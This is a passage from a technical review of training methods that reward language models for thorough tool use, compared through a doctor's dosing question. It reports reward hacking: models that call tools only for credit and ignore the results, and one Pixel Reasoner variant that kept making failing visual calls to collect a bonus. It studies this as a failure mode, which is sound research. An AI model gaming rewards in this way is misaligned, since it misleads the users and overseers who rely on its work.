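AutoSearch would treat the first query as sufficient and deduct reward for the rest. CRISP might do better because it evaluates each step against the answer the model actually gave. If that answer mentions the interaction with the blood thinner, the query that found it could count as useful. A rollout with five useful queries would then earn the same bonus as one with a single useful query. But a query that finds no relevant warning may supply no evidence for the answer and count as waste, even though a doctor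 would want to know that the model had checked.

None of the seven studies tested for this. Their benchmarks score a single final answer, and none reports coverage. Chen and colleagues call for a test set that runs from easy to hard questions, which would show whether a model limits its extra calls to hard questions, but not whether it skips sources on easy questions that are broad. Detecting that would require a paired training experiment on tasks with a known list of relevant sources.

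A stricter grader would remove much of the problem, as it would for OTC. If an answer had to draw on all five databases to be graded correct, EAPO, HDPO and SlimSearcher would penalise only calls beyond those five.

Partial credit for coverage would not be enough by itself. EAPO can use graded scores such as recall as its original reward. Suppose an answer from one query scores 0.40 for the facts it covers and an answer from five queries scores 1.00, but both still count as successful rollouts. If the failure rate is zero, the four extra calls reduce the complete answer's reward to 0.02, while the partial answer still earns 0.40. The complete answer earns more only if the model fails on at least 39% of its rollouts.

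## Training experiments that reward comprehensive tool use

Correcting underuse requires a training signal that penalizes missing calls, which a selective penalty alone does not provide. Developers have built such signals from example traces, lists of required calls, checks on individual steps and rubrics for the finished answer.

### Imitating complete traces

Supervised fine-tuning can show a model what thorough work looks like if traces of such work exist. To create these traces, dataset builders often choose the tool calls first and then write a question that requires them.

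*BioTool* did this for three providers of biomedical databases (NCBI, Ensembl and UniProt). It ran candidate calls, discarded those that returned nothing useful, and had a language model write questions that needed the remaining results. A second model checked that each result helped to answer its question, and people trained in bioinformatics reviewed what was left. This produced 7,040 question-and-call pairs. A fine-tuned Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters then scored 93.6 out of 100 for retrieving the right data, compared with 81.4 for Claude Sonnet 4.5. When the small model made database calls for GPT-5.1, annotators preferred the resulting answer 75.3% of the time and GPT-5.1's unaided answer 6.3%.

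But BioTool only teaches a model to query one database well, rather than five, because every question comes with a single call, a limitation the researchers acknowledge. Their check on the results is also lenient. One relevant fact or a partial summary is enough to pass, so the product labels alone would be enough for the doctor's question.

In *Toward a Locally Deployable Agentic Co-Scientist*, Liang, Chang and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned three models with 3 to 4 billion parameters on examples that combine several tools for early drug discovery. To build the examples, they arranged 18 tools in a graph, traced valid routes through it, and had GPT-5.5 write requests to match each route. After manual corrections, they had 1,263 pairs, each with a request and a plan.

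On 47 held-out requests that spanned several groups of tools, the models produced exactly the right sequence 91.5% to 97.9% of the time, but many of those sequences could have appeared in training with differently worded requests. When the researchers kept the tested sequences out of the training data, the models got only 45.2% to 54.8% exactly right. This drop is consistent with the models having partly memorised tool sequences. Exact match is a harsh measure, though, because a plan with two tools in the wrong order counts as a failure, just like a plan missing half its tools.

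Imitation risks teaching a model a checklist because fine-tuning makes the calls in a trace more likely without comparing that trace with one that lacks a call. A model that has imitated five queries for the doctor's question might make the same five when a pharmacist asks about tablet strengths, and ignore a sixth database that someone adds later. Some training sets also include calls that changed nothing. In *Learning to Use Tools*, Xu and Wang (2026) taught a model to use a calculator and, where a solution was already correct, appended a call to confirm it. Checking is sensible in arithmetic, but it would be wasteful wherever it seldom finds a mistake.

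Builders can also filter traces for thoroughness. In *Scaling the Horizon, Not the Parameters* (2026), the Agents-A1 team at Shanghai Artificial Intelligence Laboratory recorded the evidence that each task needed, and accepted a task only if its trace showed that the agent had consulted that evidence. The team also removed web-search traces with wrong answers, very short histories or obvious guesses. The resulting 35-billion-parameter model did well on several research benchmarks, but those scores reflect the whole training recipe, so they don't show how much the filter helped. The search tasks also require the agent to follow a chain of linked pages to one hidden name, so they are long but narrow.

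In *Proof-of-Use* (Ma, Huang and colleagues, 2025), a model trained only by imitation did much worse than one that was then trained with rewards. The researchers fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model on GPT-5's traces, which drew on several kinds of source and cited the evidence. It answered 45.5% of HotpotQA questions correctly, as judged by a language model, and 67.2% after reinforcement learning.

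### A reward for making the required calls

A coverage reward gives the model's own incomplete rollouts a lower reward than its complete ones. For this kind of training, *Synthesize and Reward* (Abdelaziz, Munawar and colleagues, 2026) built 20 simulated services, such as banking, email and shopping, with 343 tools in total. A teacher model carried out multi-step requests in these services, using accounts and products that existed in them. The researchers replayed each conversation and discarded any in which more than 30% of the calls failed. They used the remaining calls as the list of what each task required.

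The reward has five parts:

- **Validity:** whether each call names a real tool, includes the necessary inputs and runs without an error.
- **Coverage:** the share of required calls that the model made, counting a call only if it came after the calls it depends on.
- **Tool names:** the share of the model's calls that used a tool on the required list.
- **Argument values:** how many of the inputs in the matched calls had the right values.
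- **Efficiency:** zero while the model stays within a budget, and −0.5 × (excess calls ÷ budget) beyond it.

total = 0.5 × validity + 0.5 × coverage + 0.2 × names + 0.1 × values + 0.15 × efficiency

The budget is 1.5 times the number of required calls, rounded up. If the doctor's question requires one query to each of the five databases, the budget is eight calls. The table compares rollouts with two, five and nine calls, assuming that every call is valid and that the four extra calls in the longest rollout go to the same five databases.

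| Calls | Coverage | Calls over budget | Total reward | Advantage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.40 | 0 | 1.00 | −1.41 |
| 5 | 1.00 | 0 | 1.30 | +0.74 |
| 9 | 1.00 | 1 | 1.29 | +0.67 |

Each missing database lowers the reward by 0.10, while each call over the budget lowers it by about 0.01. If the grader checked only the headline answer, OTC would rank the same three rollouts in the opposite order, with advantages of +1.20 for the rollout with two calls, +0.04 for the one with five and −1.24 for the one with nine.

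GRPO can still magnify a deduction of 0.01 when a group's rollouts are otherwise equal. That does little harm here, because the efficiency term deducts nothing once the model is down to eight calls, and the task requires only five. Even within the budget, however, a sixth call to a tool that isn't on the list lowers the name score from 1 to 5/6 and the total reward by 0.03, which is more than the efficiency term deducts for a call over budget.

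A model rewarded for making tool calls might also learn to make them when none is appropriate. To prevent this, Abdelaziz and colleagues included 1,122 examples in which no tool fitted the request, out of 13,517 in total. On these examples, the model received a reward of 1 for making no calls and 0 for making any.

They trained four models with reinforcement learning (GRPO) and, for comparison, fine-tuned the same models on the same data. BFCL Multi-Turn tests sequences of function calls, τ²-bench simulates customer service, and T-Eval tests separate skills such as planning. Each cell lists the score before training, after fine-tuning and after reinforcement learning.

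| Model | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B | 18.8 / 26.2 / 29.0 | 25.0 / 19.6 / 28.6 | 76.7 / 74.7 / 78.2 |
| Qwen3-8B | 26.0 / 22.4 / 26.9 | 25.8 / 11.5 / 29.3 | 78.8 / 76.3 / 80.7 |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 13.1 / 22.5 / 16.8 | 15.0 / 15.2 / 21.8 | 66.9 / 72.2 / 73.4 |
| Granite-4.1-8B | 33.4 / 29.0 / 33.5 | 24.9 / 19.6 / 31.3 | 73.5 / 75.2 / 77.9 |

Reinforcement learning beat fine-tuning in 11 of the 12 comparisons. Fine-tuning made three of the four models worse at customer service, where a fixed sequence of steps helps little once the customer says something unexpected.

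The researchers then retrained Qwen3-4B with parts of the reward removed:

| Reward | BFCL Multi-Turn | τ²-bench | T-Eval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full | 29.0 | 28.6 | 78.2 |
| No validity | 23.8 | 30.7 | 74.8 |
| No coverage | 26.6 | 29.0 | 76.7 |
| No tool names | 23.0 | 27.8 | 75.8 |
| No argument values | 30.6 | 24.5 | 77.6 |
| No efficiency penalty | 25.0 | 28.5 | 76.5 |
| Penalty with no spare calls | 22.4 | 25.5 | 78.6 |

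In the last row, the penalty began as soon as the model exceeded the number of required calls. This did worse than no penalty on two of the three tests, which suggests that a budget should allow for exploratory calls. Removing the coverage term mattered less than one might expect, perhaps because the name score also steers the model towards the right tools.

These comparisons are less reliable than they look. Abdelaziz and colleagues repeated the main experiment with a different teacher model, and Qwen3-4B's score on BFCL Multi-Turn fell from 29.0 to 22.6. They describe the results with the two teachers as within noise. If a 6.4-point difference is noise, so are nearly all the differences in the table, where the largest is 6.6.

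The reward also doesn't depend on the final answer. A model could query all five databases, tell the doctor only to halve the dose, and still receive a reward of 1.30.

### Rewarding good decisions at each step

For most questions nobody has a list of required calls. Wu, Zhang and colleagues (2025), in *HiPRAG*, instead built the step-by-step checks from their earlier *Search Wisely* study into training, with other language models as judges. As before, a search is needless if the model could have answered the query from memory, and an error in a step without a search counts as a missed search. A correct and properly formatted rollout then earns

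1 + 0.4 × (steps that were neither needless nor missed searches ÷ all steps)

The bonus applies only to correct answers, so a model can't earn it by searching sensibly and then getting the question wrong.

According to the abstract, the method cut needless searches from over 27% in earlier baselines to 2.3%, and lowered the rate of missed searches. The 27% is a poor point of comparison because when Wu and colleagues trained their own models without the step bonus, only 3.8% to 8.4% of searches were needless. The table shows the matched runs on Qwen2.5 models, averaged over seven sets of factual questions. An answer counts as correct if it contains the reference answer.

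| Model, algorithm and bonus | Accuracy (%) | Needless searches (%) | Missed searches (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7B, GRPO, none | 61.2 | 5.2 | 43.3 |
| 7B, GRPO, full bonus | 67.2 | 2.3 | 32.6 |
| 7B, PPO, none | 53.3 | 7.6 | 33.9 |
| 7B, PPO, full bonus | 64.5 | 6.2 | 29.0 |
| 3B, PPO, none | 59.3 | 6.1 | 47.5 |
| 3B, PPO, full bonus | 64.1 | 4.9 | 38.1 |
| 3B, PPO, needless searches only | 58.8 | 4.9 | 52.7 |
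| 3B, PPO, missed searches only | 63.3 | 6.6 | 16.9 |

The full bonus reduced the rates of both needless and missed searches in every pair and raised accuracy by 5 to 11 points. The lowest rate of needless searches was 2.3%. A different model had the lowest rate of missed searches, but 29.0% of its steps that relied on memory still contained an error.

The last two rows are the most informative about underuse. When the bonus covered only needless searches, the 3B model missed more searches than it had without any bonus (52.7% against 47.5%) and was slightly less accurate. The two versions of the model differed only in the reward, and the researchers measured missed searches directly, so the result supports the worry that discouraging needless calls can also suppress useful ones. However, it is a single comparison, and the reward was not a penalty on the number of calls. When the bonus covered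 only missed searches, the rate of missed searches on these questions fell to 16.9%, while the rate of needless searches rose by only half a percentage point.

A 3B model trained with the full bonus missed fewer searches while searching less overall. It averaged 1.75 searches per question, compared with 2.45 for Search-R1, so it improved partly by searching at better moments.

HiPRAG would not help much with the doctor's question. Wu and colleagues don't penalise a step that is correct but incomplete, because they found completeness hard to judge one step at a time and expected such a penalty to cause overuse. A rollout that reads the product labels and stops contains no bad decisions, so it gets the maximum reward of 1.40. A rollout that queries all five databases gets 1.32 if the model could have answered one of the five queries from memory.

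### Penalties for not searching at all

A cruder signal is to deduct reward when a rollout contains no search. Xu, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *How to Train Your Deep Research Agent?*, added this penalty while trying to fix a different problem. They were training search models with a reward based on F1 word overlap with the reference answer, and training kept collapsing. The models increasingly gave no answer, though their accuracy on the questions they did answer stayed fairly stable. The reward did not discourage missing answers, because they earned zero, the same as wrong ones.

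Xu and colleagues deducted 0.1 from the reward if the model made no search and another 0.1 if it gave no answer. Training became stable, and accuracy rose:

| Reward | 7B, exact match (%) | 3B, exact match (%) |
|---|---|---|
| F1 | 39.1 | 28.8 |
| Exact match | 42.2 | 29.7 |
| F1 with both penalties | 42.9 | 32.1 |

The comparison adds a penalty for missing answers and a penalty for not searching at the same time, but the documented failure was missing answers, not missing searches. The penalty for not searching may therefore have contributed little to the gain.

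That penalty also makes a model tend to search even for facts it knows, because searching increases the reward unless it lowers the expected score by more than 0.1. A single search avoids the deduction, so the penalty protects against a complete collapse in tool use but doesn't encourage the model to query a second database.

### Preferring longer work on hard questions

*Toward Effective Tool-Integrated Reasoning via Self-Evolved Preference Learning* (Chen, Dong and Dou, 2026) presents Tool-Light, a method that trains on pairs of attempts instead of numerical rewards. It uses direct preference optimization (DPO), which makes the preferred attempt in each pair more likely and the rejected one less likely.

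In the first round, the preferred attempt is a correct one with few calls, and the rejected attempt is a wrong one with more. In later rounds, the choice depends on the question's difficulty. On easy questions, the preferred attempt is still a correct one with fewer calls. On hard questions, where fewer than a third of attempts succeed, the preferred attempt is the correct one with the longest chain of reasoning, and the rejected attempt is the wrong one with the shortest. The researchers intended this to teach the model to make necessary calls without losing its efficiency elsewhere.

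A 7B model trained this way averaged 58.0 on ten sets of maths and factual questions, compared with 56.6 for Tool-Star, an earlier method that starts from the same fine-tuning. When the researchers chose the preferred attempts at random, the average fell to 53.6, so the choice of pairs matters. This comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the rule for hard questions, though, and a model can reason at length without consulting many sources.

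Chen and colleagues also report a measure called Necessity, which is supposed to reflect underuse. For each question, it counts the other methods that made more calls and were wrong, then subtracts those that made fewer calls and were right. But a method that never calls a tool loses no points, because no other method can make fewer calls. It would get the best score that the other methods' results allow, even if all its own answers were wrong. So Tool-Light's high score on this measure is not evidence that it avoids underuse.

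### Rubrics for long answers

A long research report can be scored with a rubric, which is a list of criteria for the finished report, usually with weights. A judge, normally another language model, decides which criteria the report meets, and the weighted total becomes the reward. A list of calls or a short reference answer doesn't suit such a report, because it can take many forms and draw on its sources in any order.

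For the doctor's question, a rubric might look like this:

| The answer mentions | Weight |
|---|---|
| Half the usual dose | 0.20 |
| The interaction with the blood thinner | 0.30 |
| Bleeds in patients over 70 | 0.20 |
| No trial evidence at this age | 0.10 |
| Regular blood tests | 0.20 |

An answer based only on the product labels earns 0.20. Each further database adds at least 0.10, so it would be worth querying even with a penalty of 0.05 per call. Unlike a simple count of facts, the weights can also reflect how much a fact matters to the patient.

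Because a rubric scores what the answer contains, a model gains nothing by querying a database and ignoring the result. The model can also combine queries or take a different route without losing credit. But a model that recalls the drug interaction from memory earns the same as one that looked it up, even though the database may have changed since training. Vague criteria can also encourage padding. None of the training experiments described here uses a full rubric, so these effects are inferred from how the reward works. Jeong's biomedical benchmark graded answers against a checklist, but only to test finished models.

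### Calls made only for credit

Rewarding a model for calling tools gives it an incentive to call them and ignore the results. Ma and colleagues say a model is tool-call hacking when it earns a high reward although its reasoning doesn't depend on what its tools returned. They describe two forms. In one, the model uses the same few tools for everything. In the other, it calls tools, but changing the results would not change its answer.

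In the first form, the model overuses one source and underuses the rest. This can develop even when training doesn't reward coverage. Ma and colleagues added more sources to DeepResearcher's original web tools and retrained it with rewards only for correct format and correct answers. During training, its calls concentrated on a narrower set of tools. It was less accurate than the original two-tool version on five of seven question sets, including HotpotQA, where accuracy fell from 64.3% to 61.7%.

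Their remedy, Proof-of-Use, requires the model to state after each tool result whether the result was helpful and, if so, which passages it will rely on. Training then combines three rewards:

1. The model earns credit for each step in which its verdict and citations are consistent and the cited passages exist.
2. The training software swaps the cited passages for unrelated text and recalculates the probability that the model would call the result helpful. The reward rises if that probability falls. For results that the model called unhelpful, the software inserts a passage that looks relevant, and the reward rises if the probability goes up.
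3. A judge scores how well the cited evidence supports the final answer. As training progresses, the weight shifts from this score to whether the answer is correct.

If the model queries the interactions database and cites its warning about the blood thinner, replacing that warning with unrelated text should change the model's verdict. If the verdict stays the same, it didn't depend on the warning. The first reward also doesn't penalize fruitless searches, since the model can label a result unhelpful and still earn full credit for the step. A doctor may well want the model to check for recent safety notices even if there are none.

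The trained model beat the DeepResearcher version with the same tools on all seven question sets. On BioASQ, a set of biomedical questions, it scored 45.6 to DeepResearcher's 37.1 when both could use a biomedical search tool neither had seen in training. Adding a deliberately irrelevant tool lowered its score only to 43.9, whereas the two-tool DeepResearcher fell from 38.9 to 31.8. Ma and colleagues first fine-tuned their model on GPT-5 traces, which may account for some of its advantage.

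These rewards discourage empty calls, but they don't reward completeness. For example, the answer "Yes, at half the usual dose", with a citation to the product label, is fully supported by its evidence even if it is incomplete.

Another approach is to reward a neglected tool only while it remains neglected. Su, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Pixel Reasoner*, trained a 7B model that could zoom in on images and select frames from videos. The model was much better at reasoning in text, and under ordinary reinforcement learning the share of rollouts that used the visual tools fell from about 55% to zero in 240 steps. Su and colleagues added a bonus for each rollout that used a visual tool, in proportion to

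max(target share − current share of rollouts that use the tools, 0)

With a target of 30%, for example, the bonus would be largest when almost no rollouts used the tools, half as large at 15%, and zero at 30% or above. A model therefore can't keep earning the bonus by making pointless calls once enough rollouts use the tools. A separate penalty applied to rollouts with too many visual operations.

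Even with the bonus, tool use dipped at first, then stayed level for about 150 steps. After 200 steps, well past the point where the model would have abandoned the tools without the bonus, tool use rose sharply and eventually reached about 80%. The final model averaged 2.5 points higher across four benchmarks than the one trained without the bonus. The bonus probably has to start early, while some rollouts still use the tools.

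One variant did exploit the bonus. Su and colleagues had first trained it on examples of successful tool use but none of recovering from errors. Its visual operations failed more and more often, but it kept attempting them, which earned the bonus, and worked out its answers from text alone. It scored lower on all four benchmarks than the model trained with no bonus. Rewarding a model for trying a tool seems to help only if the model can already use the tool well enough to benefit.

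*Pixelis* (2026), a later study of visual tools, supports the same conclusion. When trained with a curiosity bonus but no reward for coherent steps, the model hopped between tools and its sequences of steps became less stable. Combining the bonus with a coherence reward and a light penalty on tool calls improved accuracy and made tool use more consistent.

### Deciding which calls are required

Rewarding or measuring completeness requires a standard for what counts as complete, and few of these studies had one. Abdelaziz and colleagues tracked coverage of the required calls during training, and it rose clearly in three of their four models. Liang and colleagues compared whole plans with reference plans. HiPRAG, Proof-of-Use, Tool-Light, and Xu and colleagues used questions with short answers, so they measured accuracy along with various features of the search process. BioTool's annotators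 judged how informative the answers were, but each question involved only one call. None of the studies reports what share of the relevant sources were used in the final answer with and without the new reward.

Where a list of required calls does exist, its omissions become part of the training. Abdelaziz and colleagues took theirs from a teacher model's conversations. Suppose that a teacher answering the doctor's question queried only the product labels and the interactions database. The list then has two calls and the budget is three:

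| Databases queried | Coverage of the list | Total reward |
|---|---|---|
| The 2 on the list | 1.00 | 1.30 |
| All 5 | 1.00 | 1.13 |

The thorough model loses 0.05 for exceeding the budget and 0.12 because three of its five calls went to tools not on the list. The reward was meant to encourage coverage but now discourages it, and the training records would show perfect coverage either way.

A list can also be too long or too specific. If one query could return both the label and the interactions, a model that used it would make four calls instead of five and lose 0.10 for the missing call. TAE-Bench avoids this problem because it doesn't score models on the share of listed items they obtain. Matching on the form of a call can instead give a model too much credit. Under Abdelaziz and colleagues' coverage term, a query to the side-effect database counts if it fills in the right fields, even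 if it asks about the wrong age group. Wrong values reduce only the smaller argument score, so a model could earn most of the credit for a search that wouldn't find the bleeds in patients over 70.

Developers can reduce these errors by having specialists write the list, accepting several routes to the same fact, and scoring the facts in the answer along with the calls. This work is expensive, and developers must repeat it whenever someone adds a database or an existing source's coverage changes.
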